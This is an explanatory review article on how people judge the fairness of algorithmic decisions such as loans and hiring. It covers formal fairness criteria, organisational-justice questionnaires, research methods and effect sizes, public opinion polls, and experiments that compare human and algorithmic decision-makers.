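# What makes people judge an AI system fair or unfair: perceived bias and harm, identity, transparency and control

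## What perceived fairness means and how it is measured

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person, such as whether they get a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or bail. Perceived fairness is how fair people say such a decision, procedure or system is, usually on a numerical rating scale. People may judge a system unfair even if it meets an outside standard, such as a statistical test of fairness, or judge it fair even if it does not. Researchers take these tests from computer science and most of their questionnaires from organisational psychology.

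Suppose a bank uses such a system and refuses a woman a loan. An auditor examining the system collects thousands of decisions, groups the applicants by a trait such as sex or ethnicity, and compares how often the bank approved each group and how often its decisions were wrong for each group. The woman has only her own decision to go on, and she wants to know whether her record justified a refusal, whether the bank had its facts right, whether the reason in the letter is the real one, and why nobody would talk to her. She cannot learn any of this from the auditor's figures. Researchers call her the decision subject, meaning the person the decision is about, and they call anyone who judges her case from outside an observer.

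### What an audit tests

Group bias is a systematic difference between social groups in a system's errors or results, whether or not anyone notices it. Auditors test for it with formal criteria, and two are common. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so a bank would have to approve the same share of loan applicants from each group. Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalised odds, would require the bank to refuse the same share of each group's applicants who would have repaid, and to approve the same share of each group's applicants who would have defaulted.

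The two criteria usually conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, approved | 4 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 52 (52%) | 31 (31%) |

The error rates are identical for both groups, but the bank approves 52% of group A and 31% of group B, so demographic parity fails. If the bank approved 52 people in group B as well, at least 22 of them would default, because the group has only 30 good borrowers. The bank would then be approving at least 31% of group B's defaulters, compared with 10% of group A's, so the error rates would differ.

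If a share r of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share t of the repayers and a share f of the defaulters, the group's approval rate is t × r + f × (1 − r). When t and f are the same for both groups, the gap in approval rates is (t − f) times the difference in r, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The gap is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, which would mean the system's decisions do not distinguish repayers from defaulters.

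*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of the experiments and surveys in this field, cites a count of more than 20 definitions of fairness. Some compare similar individuals instead of groups, and some use a causal model to estimate what difference a person's race or sex made to the decision.

Asking the public which fairness criterion is right has not produced a consistent answer. In a 2019 experiment that Starke and colleagues review, demographic parity best matched most respondents' choices. In another, from 2020, respondents preferred equal false positive rates (the share of harmless people whom a system wrongly flags) to equal accuracy. Two studies of loans found most approval for dividing the money in proportion to the candidates' repayment rates. These results do not flatly contradict each other, because the researchers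 offered respondents different options, but they give an auditor no single criterion that could represent lay opinion. In *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, a 2023 study of hiring, Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues argue that mathematical fairness alone will not win people's acceptance or trust.

### Four kinds of perceived fairness

Organisational psychologists were asking employees about the fairness of pay, promotions and layoffs long before anyone rated an algorithm. Employees judged fairness by several sets of rules. Equity theory, from the 1960s, holds that people judge results by comparing what they get with what they put in. Research on courtroom procedure in the 1970s added voice, the chance to be heard, which later led to the distinction between control over a process and control over its outcome. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal set out rules for procedures,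 including consistency, accuracy and the suppression of bias. From the mid-1980s researchers argued that people also judge how a decision-maker treats them personally, and in 1993 Jerald Greenberg divided this treatment into respect and explanation. Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire measures all four kinds of fairness, covering results, procedures, respect and explanation. The items below are modelled on it and adapted to the refused loan.

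| Kind | What people judge | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | Who gets what | The decision is justified, given my financial record. |
| Procedural fairness | The process behind the decision | The bank applied its rules consistently. |
| Informational fairness | Whether the explanation was adequate and truthful | The bank was candid with me about its reasons. |
| Interpersonal fairness | Respectful treatment | The bank treated me with respect. |

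Respondents answer from 1 ("to a very small extent") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). Colquitt, Long and colleagues (2015) point out in *Adding the "In" to Justice* that the four kinds correlate strongly with one another and predict how fair people find their treatment overall.

The same authors point out that the standard items measure how far a decision-maker followed the rules but not how far he broke them. They interviewed 50 executive MBA students twice, a month apart, once about just treatment by supervisors and once about unjust treatment. "It depends" reactions, in which students considered the situation and the supervisor's intent, came up 65 times in the interviews about injustice and 13 times in those about justice. In a follow-up field study, a questionnaire with both kinds of item explained more of employees' reactions than the usual one-sided version. In the refused-loan example,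 an applicant who heard nothing and one the bank lied to could both give the lowest score to "the bank was candid with me".

Researchers who applied the four kinds of fairness to algorithms sometimes changed their meanings, so two studies of distributive or interactional fairness may have measured different things. Starke and colleagues describe an algorithm's interpersonal fairness as leaving protected data alone and respecting privacy, rather than as courtesy. They also note that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" only for the choice of input data, such as whether a model may use race. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a study of hiring and bail, one distributive item concerned whether people from different demographic groups are equally likely to get the job, given similar qualifications. This item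 measures a belief about group bias, whereas Colquitt's distributive items concern the respondent's own result. *Perceived fairness of algorithmic decision-making and university teachers' job burnout* (2026) uses three kinds of fairness instead of four, and its "interactional" kind covers room for individual needs and appeals.

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) at the University of Mainz try to combine the auditor's approach to fairness with the psychologist's. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, they argue that a system is fair only if auditors can verify it formally from end to end and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. In this framework, people take in information about the system, either by thinking it through or by relying on surface cues. They combine this information with what they already believed to form a mental model of what the system looks at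 and how it decides, and they compare that model with their norms. Different people weigh the four kinds differently. Time pressure, motivation and knowledge of AI affect how much thought people put in.

If this is right, it explains how a system with equal error rates can look unjust, since the applicant judges the system as she understands it. A mistaken understanding can also make a biased system look fair, so the framework requires judgements to be informed and well calibrated before they count. The framework also associates distributive fairness with demographic parity. This holds for someone who thinks results should be equal across groups, but it seems too general, because someone who thinks a loan should depend on the borrower's record might well object to equal approval rates in the example above. The group presented the framework in September 2026 as work in progress, before any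 interviews or experiments, so it remains a set of hypotheses.

### How researchers study the judgement

The most common tool is the vignette experiment, in which researchers randomly give people different versions of a short written case and ask them to rate it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described cases of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and varied in four steps how the decision was divided between a human official and a machine. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in average ratings must come from the wording that varied. Vignettes cost little to run, and they can cover cases that ethics boards would not allow researchers to stage.

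People who read vignettes are observers who, unlike decision subjects, have nothing to lose. They also know whatever the text tells them, including facts an applicant would rarely learn, such as the approval rates of two ethnic groups. A vignette can therefore show that people object to a disparity once they know of it, but not whether anyone living under the system would find out.

Some researchers therefore give participants a decision that they believe is real. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran a study in 39 courses at a German university where students had to be assigned presentation or project topics anyway. The students, who had a real, if modest, stake in the result, entered their preferences in an online tool. Some courses then heard that the lecturer had allocated the topics and others that an AI had, although the procedure was identical. The lecturers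 revealed the truth after the survey.

This realistic setting gave the researchers less control. They assigned whole courses to conditions, not individual students, and kept only 329 of the 614 participants, mostly because many of the others had already taken part in an earlier course. They could randomise what students heard about the decision-maker but not how much each student liked the topic, so any finding about outcome favourability (whether the decision was good or bad for the person judging it) is a correlation. It would also be unethical to run the same experiment with mortgage decisions.

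Simulations fall in between. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) put 215 people through a live spoken job interview with an AI avatar, then sent them all the same scripted rejection. No job was at stake, but the participants experienced the interview and rejection themselves. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants played loan applicants facing a bank's AI system. The researchers added up each participant's ratings, told them whether the total suggested "fair" or "unfair", and invited them to correct it, a check that few studies make on their own scores.

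In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random. A respondent might compare two benefit systems. One makes errors in 5% of cases, explains its decisions and allows no appeal, while the other makes errors in 10% of cases, explains nothing and lets a caseworker overrule it. Over thousands of such choices, the analyst can isolate each feature's average effect across variations in the others. This method is better suited to studying trade-offs than single ratings are, because people asked about accuracy, explanation and appeal one at a time tend to want all of them. But respondents must pick one option even if they would reject both, so the results show which systems people prefer but not whether they find any of them acceptable. Respondents also see every feature listed in a table, which real systems do not provide.

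Opinion surveys measure views of AI in general, without describing a scenario. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents rated on a 5-point scale whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. The average was 2.92, just below the midpoint. With a good sample, such a survey can show how common a view is and which other views go with it, but not what causes it. Each respondent may also be picturing a different system.

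In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence*, van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves (2023) examined 200 papers from two leading computer science conferences and found that most studies observed each participant only once. How people's fairness judgements change over months of using a system is largely unknown.

### Reading the effect sizes

Three measures of effect size recur in the results: points on the rating scale, percentage of the scale's range, and standard deviations. If people who receive an explanation rate a decision 4.8 on average on a 7-point scale, and people who receive none rate it 4.0, the effect is 0.8 points, or about 13% of the six-point range from 1 to 7. On a 5-point scale, 0.8 points would be 20% of the range, so results from the two scales need converting before they can be compared. If ratings typically lie 1.5 points from their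 average (the standard deviation), a 0.8-point effect is roughly half a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call medium.

Partial eta squared expresses an effect as a share of variation. It is the variation in ratings that one feature accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the whole design leaves unexplained. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. With two groups of equal size, the explanation in the example would have a partial eta squared of about 0.07. That seems small for a shift most researchers would be glad to find, because people disagree so much about fairness for reasons that no experimenter controls. The measure is called "partial" because it leaves out variation that other features in the design account for, so the same effect can yield a larger figure in a more elaborate experiment.

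Conjoint studies report effects as changes in choice probability, in percentage points. When respondents choose between two systems and half of the systems shown include a right of appeal, a 10-point effect means that people chose systems with an appeal 55% of the time and systems without one 45% of the time. The effect doesn't measure how many people care about appeals. It could be 10 points because everyone cares a little, or because a large minority cares a great deal while others dislike the idea.

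### The state of the questionnaires

All three measures depend on the questions behind them, which are a weak point in the field. Starke and colleagues searched four databases in March 2021 for English-language publications since 2010 whose titles paired a word such as "algorithm" with one such as "fair" or "bias". They screened 2,566 records, including 99 reports and preprints found by hand, and kept 39 studies. The title search could easily have missed a paper on "trust" that also measured fairness. Of the 39 studies, 23 took place only in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. Criminal justice was the most common subject, with eleven studies. Seven studies relied on a single question of the "how fair was the decision?" type, and 16 adapted existing questionnaires. The reviewers found no validated scale with several dimensions, meaning one shown on fresh samples to measure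 what its items name and to distinguish the kinds of fairness it claims to distinguish. The 2022 journal version extended the review to 58 studies, and the evidence still came almost entirely from Western democracies.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) uses a typical adapted measure. Participants rated six statements on a 7-point scale, including that the process is fair, that it is fair to job-seekers, that it will lead the organisation to make great hiring decisions and that it will make mistakes. The 2024 loan game used nearly the same list, with a bank in place of the employer. The six items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which approaches 1 as people answer a set of items more alike. That is an excellent score, but we would also expect it if respondents were simply reporting whether they liked the system.

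In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, a 2025 workshop paper, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues re-examined 43 of the studies that Starke's group had identified. They counted 19 with single-item measures, compared with seven in the 2021 review, though the two counts cover different sets of studies. Only one of the 43 offered even a partial validation. They then adapted the four-part organisational questionnaire to AI chatbots and tested it on 122 Americans. Factor analysis, which groups items by how closely the answers move together, should have produced four clusters but produced only one. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that other studies using the same adapted scale have the same problem. The sample was small, and chatbots seldom make decisions about their users, so participants may have had less basis for distinguishing the four kinds of fairness than they would if an AI had refused them a loan. Still,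 researchers who report an effect on procedural but not on distributive fairness now have to show that their participants told the two apart.

No validated scale for the four kinds seems to have appeared since, though several related scales have. Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) developed and validated a scale of attitudes towards algorithmic decision-making over three studies. It measures beliefs about how objective, ethical and capable such systems are, which is closer to a general attitude than to a judgement of one decision. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* reports tests on 752 British users of language models and treats fairness as one of eight aspects of a single trustworthiness score. Mishra and Khazanchi (2025), in *Perceived Fairness And The Machine Learning Development Process*, propose a scale for how fairly developers build a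 system.

The samples have widened a little. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed university students in Bangladesh because, they write, existing research remains largely Western-centric. Answers to the same questionnaire can also depend on who is asked. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision Making*, repeated earlier research with 150 people connected to the law, whose views of fairness differed from those of the earlier participants.

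Ready-made items also limit what respondents can express. In the 2024 study *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, participants rated vignettes and then explained their ratings in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 23 categories. Some concerned the data or the tool, but others concerned the human side of decision-making and the effect of AI on society, topics that a six-item questionnaire about one process can hardly cover.

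The experiments are still useful despite these limits. If two randomly formed groups answer the same questions about the same case and one group's average is 0.8 points higher, the difference is real even on a crude scale, and whatever varied between the groups caused it. Comparing levels of perceived fairness across studies is much riskier, because the questions, the cases and the people all differ.

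## What the public believes about bias in AI and in human decisions

An applicant who learns that software assessed her usually already has opinions about AI. In the Mainz framework, those opinions help form her mental model of the system. They may make up most of it, because a refusal letter explains so little. Surveys give a rough picture of what people expect from AI, but the answers depend on whether the question mentions a human decision-maker. Experiments in which people judge a particular decision complicate the picture further.

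### Concern about AI bias

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. Asked how concerned they were about "bias in decisions made by AI", 29% of respondents said they were extremely concerned, 26% very concerned, 30% somewhat concerned, and 14% not too or not at all concerned.

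The first two figures add up to 55%, but bias still ranked last among the seven worries Pew asked about, just behind job loss (56%) and well behind inaccurate information (66%) and impersonation (78%). Pew also surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Among these experts, 55% were also highly concerned about bias, which ranked fourth, far ahead of job loss (25%).

Pew then asked whether today's AI would do certain jobs better or worse than the people who do them now. Three of the jobs involve decisions about individuals.

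| Decision | Respondents | AI better | About the same | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Public | 11% | 15% | 51% | 22% |
| | Experts | 19% | 18% | 55% | 8% |
| Loans | Public | 19% | 20% | 39% | 23% |
| | Experts | 41% | 17% | 31% | 10% |
| Parole | Public | 10% | 11% | 49% | 29% |
| | Experts | 20% | 16% | 48% | 16% |

The public and the experts mostly agree that AI would do worse than people at making hiring and parole decisions. On loans, the experts lean towards AI and the public towards people. The question was about overall performance, so "worse" could mean more biased, more often mistaken or less humane.

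Many Americans also suspect that AI designers consider some groups more than others. In the same survey, 40% said that designers take the experiences and views of White adults into account at least somewhat well, compared with 19% for Black adults and 17% for Hispanic adults. The figures were 42% for men and 27% for women. For each group, around four in ten respondents were unsure. Since Pew asked the same question in November 2021, the share answering "well" had fallen by six to nine points for all six groups in the question, so the gaps between groups had hardly changed. Americans seem to have lost confidence in AI designers generally, without concluding that the designers had become more one-sided.

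These answers are more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since, but general unease about it has not changed much. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% in August 2024 and 37% in 2021. Concern about bias is therefore less likely to have shifted dramatically, though it could change independently of general unease.

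It is harder to know what respondents had in mind. When Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology they first think of when they think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). None of the leading answers was a system that makes decisions about people. Someone who worries about "bias in decisions made by AI" may therefore be thinking of a chatbot's slanted political answers rather than a refused loan.

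### Support for safeguards

A more recent poll asked about specific decisions. In May 2026, the firm Voss Research and Strategy surveyed 1,000 US adults for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations that campaigns for AI legislation. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports that 75% favoured making companies show that any AI they use to decide on jobs, loans or housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability. A ban on uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender had 73% support, and 66% supported testing systems for racial and gender bias before anyone uses them in hiring, housing or lending. Each proposal had majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

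The sponsor has an interest in high numbers. It published them in *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (The Leadership Conference, 2026) on the same day that it led a letter asking the Democratic AI Commission for a federal law with mandatory bias testing. This doesn't make the results wrong, but the method deserves more caution than Pew's. Voss used an opt-in online panel, whose members had volunteered to take surveys. Weighting by age, education, race, region and vote can correct for only some of the ways volunteers differ from everyone else, and the stated margin of error of 3.1 points strictly applies only to random samples. Voss also showed at least some of the proposals to only part of the sample. Respondents said whether they favoured or opposed each proposal on a list, with no mention of cost, delay or any argument against it, and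 few people will oppose preventing discrimination when asked that way.

The most informative part of the poll is The Leadership Conference's breakdown of the results by whether respondents expect AI to help or harm them.

| What respondents expect from AI | Favour proof of non-discrimination | Favour bias testing before use |
|---|---|---|
| It will help them | 81% | 74% |
| It will neither help nor harm them | 68% | 50% |
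| It will harm them | 73% | 68% |

Optimists were the most likely to favour both proposals, which suggests that the demand for safeguards is not mostly hostility to AI. However, a larger share of pessimists, who expect harm, strongly favoured testing (54% against 45%). People who expect no effect on themselves were the least interested, and only half of them wanted testing. Perhaps they see little reason to care how systems work if they don't expect to encounter them. The subgroups are small enough that gaps of a few points mean little, but the 24-point gap on testing between the first two rows is hard to attribute to chance.

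Neither Pew nor Voss asked how much bias people expect from human recruiters and loan officers. A respondent who thinks AI is biased but people are more biased would give the same answers as one who thinks AI is biased and people are fair. The two would presumably react very differently to a bank that replaced its loan officers with software.

### Asking about humans first

Researchers at the University of Exeter, the University of Utah and Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary asked more than 11,000 people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in hiring for a public-sector job. Each respondent answered once about a selection process run by AI and once about human recruiters. The researchers varied only the order of the two questions, at random. The respondents lived in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, and came from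 YouGov's online panels, in samples designed to resemble each country's population. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning that they put their plans on record in advance.

Whichever question came first shifted the answer to the second in AI's favor relative to human recruiters. People who first considered discrimination by human recruiters were less concerned about discrimination by AI than people who started with AI. People who first considered AI were more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters than people who started with humans.

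The university announced the results in two press releases, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* (University of Exeter) and *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (University of Exeter). Both give the same countries, panel, question and design, so they almost certainly describe one experiment. Neither gives effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the order of the questions changed opinion. With 11,000 respondents, even a very small shift can be statistically reliable.

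Florian Stoeckel, the Exeter political scientist who speaks for the study, explains both shifts by comparison. He says that thinking about prejudiced recruiters makes AI look consistent and impartial, and that thinking about AI draws attention to recruiters' faults. This makes most sense if respondents think humans are more likely to discriminate. But the same shifts could occur if respondents think AI is more likely to discriminate and want their two answers to be consistent. People asked about AI first would give it a high rating for likelihood of discrimination, then raise their rating for humans to match. People asked about humans first would give them a low rating, then lower their rating for AI. The average rating for each question when it was asked first would help separate the two explanations, but the press releases don't include these figures.

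On either explanation, an organisation could reduce concern about bias in its AI without making the system less biased. Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI may point to the failings of human decision-makers instead of showing that a particular system works fairly.

### The same decision from a person and a machine

The Exeter respondents did not judge a specific decision. In other studies, researchers describe a decision and tell some participants that a person made it and others that an algorithm did. Many of these studies concern algorithm aversion, a tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better.

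*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 effect sizes from 73 samples in 53 studies, with 24,578 participants. In a typical study, participants read that they had applied for a job and that either an algorithm or a human resources professional had decided on their application. On average, people gave lower ratings for fairness, justice, trust and the employer's appeal when an algorithm had made the decision.

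Each effect is a correlation r between the decision-maker (0 for a human, 1 for an algorithm) and the rating. If the two groups are the same size, their ratings differ by 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations. The averages below come from the version of the analysis in Moritz's dissertation, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025), and the last column uses this formula to convert them to standard deviations.

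| Reaction | Average correlation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Interactional justice (respect and explanation) | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Trust | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Attractiveness of the employer | −0.16 | 0.32 |

If fairness ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, algorithms are rated about 0.4 points lower than humans. This effect is small and varies a lot. Moritz's estimates of how far the true effects on fairness differ within and between studies combine to a standard deviation of about 0.23, well above the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, nearly three in ten favour the algorithm. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, cites what looks like one of these cases, a 2024 study of job applications titled *When AI is Perceived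 to Be Fairer than a Human*.

Moritz and colleagues found two features of the studies that could explain some of the variation. When the algorithm made the decision alone, the average correlation across all reactions was −0.16, and when it only supported a human decision-maker, the correlation was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation was also stronger among people who faced the algorithm's decision (−0.14) than among people who worked with the system (−0.04), although this difference was no longer reliable when the researchers counted only reactions to the system and not to the employer.

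Ratings were about equally negative whether the task was an interview, the screening of applications or career development. They also didn't differ reliably by whether the decision had a high or a low impact on the participant, or by whether the system was called "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation". Participants' nationality mattered only for reactions to the employer, which were negative in the United States and Germany and slightly positive, though not reliably so, in India. The justice results showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weaker effects may have gone unpublished, but correcting for it moved the average only from −0.17 to −0.15.

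All the studies concern employment, so the averages may not apply to loans, benefits or bail. Vignettes of this kind also rarely include the decision-maker's track record, so participants may rate the algorithm lower because they assume it would make more mistakes, not because they object to machines as such.

### When the track record is the same

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, removed that ambiguity by showing participants both the predictions and the outcomes. They recruited 179 Americans on an online job marketplace and showed them ten loan applicants, one at a time. Four of the five men and four of the five women had repaid their loans. For each applicant, participants saw a prediction of how likely repayment was, guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant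 had repaid, and rated the prediction. Half of the participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and the other half read that a "statistical model" had.

Everyone saw four mistakes, all involving borrowers who had repaid their loans but whom the analyst or model had judged likely to default. In the unbiased version, these borrowers were two men and two women. In the biased version, they were the only four women who had repaid, and all the predictions for men were correct.

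After all ten applicants, participants rated the model's predictions 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's. They also rated the predictions harder to understand, by 0.41, though they had the same information about both. When asked whether their own bank should use this analyst or model, they rated the model lower by 0.53. They also judged it less accurate, by 0.27, though the two records were identical. So the lower ratings can't come only from a guess that algorithms perform worse, since participants had just seen the model perform as well as the analyst.

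Participants rated the analyst and the model about equally before the first mistake. Ratings of both fell afterward, but ratings of the model fell further. People seem willing to give a machine a chance at first, but to forgive its mistakes less readily than a person's.

Perceived fairness fell 0.43 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst after the first mistake among participants who saw the biased predictions. Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between the two drops among participants who saw the unbiased predictions. Participants rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model.

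The evidence that bias widens the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. Each of the four conditions had only about 45 people, and the differences in the unbiased version pointed the same way, so a significant result in one version and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the two versions differ. The timing is also a problem, because at the first mistake participants in the biased version had seen only one creditworthy woman judged a bad credit risk, which is little evidence of a pattern.

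The participants' comments at the end, when they had seen the whole pattern, are better evidence that they noticed it. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of the 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of the 44 about the analyst. A quarter of the comments about the analyst included praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. One participant who had watched the analyst write off every woman wrote, "I think he/she was very fair". There were few comments, but they are consistent with the ratings.

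In a survey experiment at the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) described identical decisions about employment and unemployment, attributing them to either people or algorithms. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* reports that respondents were more likely to call the algorithmic decisions unfair, error-prone and opaque, but not consistently more likely to call them biased. This suggests that something other than perceived prejudice made the algorithmic decisions seem less fair.

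### Unfair but less outrageous

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) seems to contradict the loan experiment. Participants were told about companies whose hiring discriminated against women, with either an algorithm or a person responsible. They were less outraged when the algorithm was responsible, mainly because they did not think it had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company liable.

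The results are compatible because people rate the fairness of a decision or a procedure, but they feel outrage at somebody. A driver overcharged by a faulty parking meter will call the charge unfair without thinking that the meter dislikes him. Similarly, a rejected woman could rate an algorithm as less fair than a sexist manager and still be angrier at the manager.

The experiments also gave participants different information. Bigman and colleagues told participants that discrimination had taken place. Participants in the loan experiment had to infer it from ten cases, and they could have mistaken a human analyst's bias for honest errors of judgement. People may give a human the benefit of the doubt while the evidence is ambiguous, but condemn the human more strongly once it is clear. That would explain both the praise for the biased analyst and the outrage at a known discriminator, but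 an experiment would need to vary how certain the discrimination is to test this.

People don't always distinguish sharply between a faulty machine and a prejudiced person. One participant in the loan experiment called the statistical model "pretty sexist", even though a model has no motives.

The evidence on responsibility is more mixed than the evidence on outrage. In the RAND experiment, respondents were slightly more willing to take legal action over a problematic decision by an algorithm than over one by a person. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands that compared discrimination by algorithms and by humans in public services. The results indicate that citizens do not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminates. People may expect more of a government agency than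 of a private company, or they may blame an organisation for choosing a bad system even when they are not angry at the system. Either way, the lower outrage that Bigman and colleagues found does not mean the public will let an organisation blame the software.

### Impartial, but blind to circumstances

If people don't consistently see algorithms as more biased, something else must lower the fairness ratings. Min Kyung Lee proposed an explanation in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), an experiment comparing managers' and algorithms' decisions at work. Participants considered the algorithm about as fair as a manager for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair for tasks that seemed to need human skills, such as hiring or evaluating an employee. As Moritz summarises the argument, judging a person takes intuition, experience and an understanding of emotions,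 which programmers can't easily write into code.

This idea predicts a smaller penalty for screening applications than for interviewing, because screening is more mechanical. But the meta-analysis found nearly the same average penalty for screening (−0.15) and interviewing (−0.17). Moritz suggests that the tasks may have been too similar, since all of them came from personnel work. This is a plausible defence of Lee's theory, because to an applicant even CV screening is a judgement about a person. A proper test would need to include tasks that don't involve judging anyone.

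In experiments on personnel decisions, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020, *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*) found that people saw algorithms as reductive. They assumed that an algorithm would count what it could measure and leave out qualitative information and context, so they considered its decisions less fair than identical ones by a human. The woman whom the bank refused, for example, might have missed three payments while she was in hospital. She can imagine telling a loan officer about this, whether or not he would really have listened, but she assumes that the software counts only the missed payments.

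This explanation fits the largest effects in the meta-analysis, which were for interactional justice (respect and explanation), and it also fits the RAND results. A person can think an algorithm ignores her circumstances, makes mistakes and gives no reasons, and still not think it is prejudiced against her.

Ignoring personal circumstances can also count in an algorithm's favour, because the algorithm then seems to ignore the things that a prejudiced recruiter would notice. Such a system looks fair by two of Leventhal's rules for fair procedures, consistency and the suppression of bias, but less fair by a third, accuracy, if the circumstances it leaves out are relevant. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, point out that women often experience discrimination in human decisions and may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral assessment, even though algorithms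 can reproduce the same bias.

How people weigh these considerations probably depends on the human they imagine in the algorithm's place. An algorithm looks crude compared with a manager who knows an employee's work and would hear her out, but safer than a stranger who might hold her surname or sex against her. Many of the vignettes describe the human decision-maker only by job title, so participants can picture a reasonable one, whereas participants in the Exeter study answered direct questions about recruiters who discriminate.

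## How perceived harm affects judgements of fairness

Perceived harm is how much damage a person believes a decision, error or output does, to themselves or to others. People would presumably judge an algorithm more harshly the more damage they think it can do. Someone who believes a system is biased, for example, may not mind much if it only recommends films. Researchers have used the word "harm" to mean at least four different things.

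| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Stakes: how much a decision matters to the life of the person it concerns | Software decides on a mortgage, or it picks the next song. |
| Severity of an error | A bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and corrects itself the next day, or the buyer loses the house. |
| Type of error | A bank refuses someone who would have repaid, or approves someone who then defaults. |
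| Harm to a group's image or dignity | A photo app finds ovens in pictures of women where there are none. |

A mortgage decision has high stakes even when the bank gets it right, and a wrong label in a photo app can offend people without causing them material loss. Several of the studies also measure what people find harmful but not what they find unfair, so they don't show whether harm makes a system seem unfair.

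### Stakes

*Exploring User Opinions of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Smith, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 30 people, mostly college students, about systems that choose what to show a user, such as those used by Netflix, Amazon and Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers. Such a system can match each user's tastes closely or spread attention more evenly among the people whose films, goods or loan requests it lists. Most participants would give up some personal matching as the risk to those people grew, though none wanted to drop it altogether. Many said that fairness should be a central goal when a system recommends housing, jobs, healthcare or financial products.

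Starke and colleagues cite these interviews as showing that people view discrimination in housing and job recommendations as more harmful than discrimination in music and film recommendations. Smith and colleagues quote only one participant making that contrast, who said that unfair housing or job recommendations have "larger consequences than what movie you watched tonight". Plenty of people would probably agree, but 30 exploratory interviews can't show how many. The participants were also talking about how much fairness matters in each setting. A person can think that fairness matters far more for mortgages than for films and still consider a particular mortgage system fair.

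People do not always judge an AI as less fair than a human when the stakes are high. In a 2020 survey experiment, a national sample of 958 people judged high- and low-impact decisions made by either an AI or a human expert in the media, health and justice. According to Starke and colleagues, respondents rated the AI as fairer than the human in high-impact health and justice decisions. The researchers excluded about 28% of the responses based on a check of whether respondents had taken in the scenario, but including them changed the results little.

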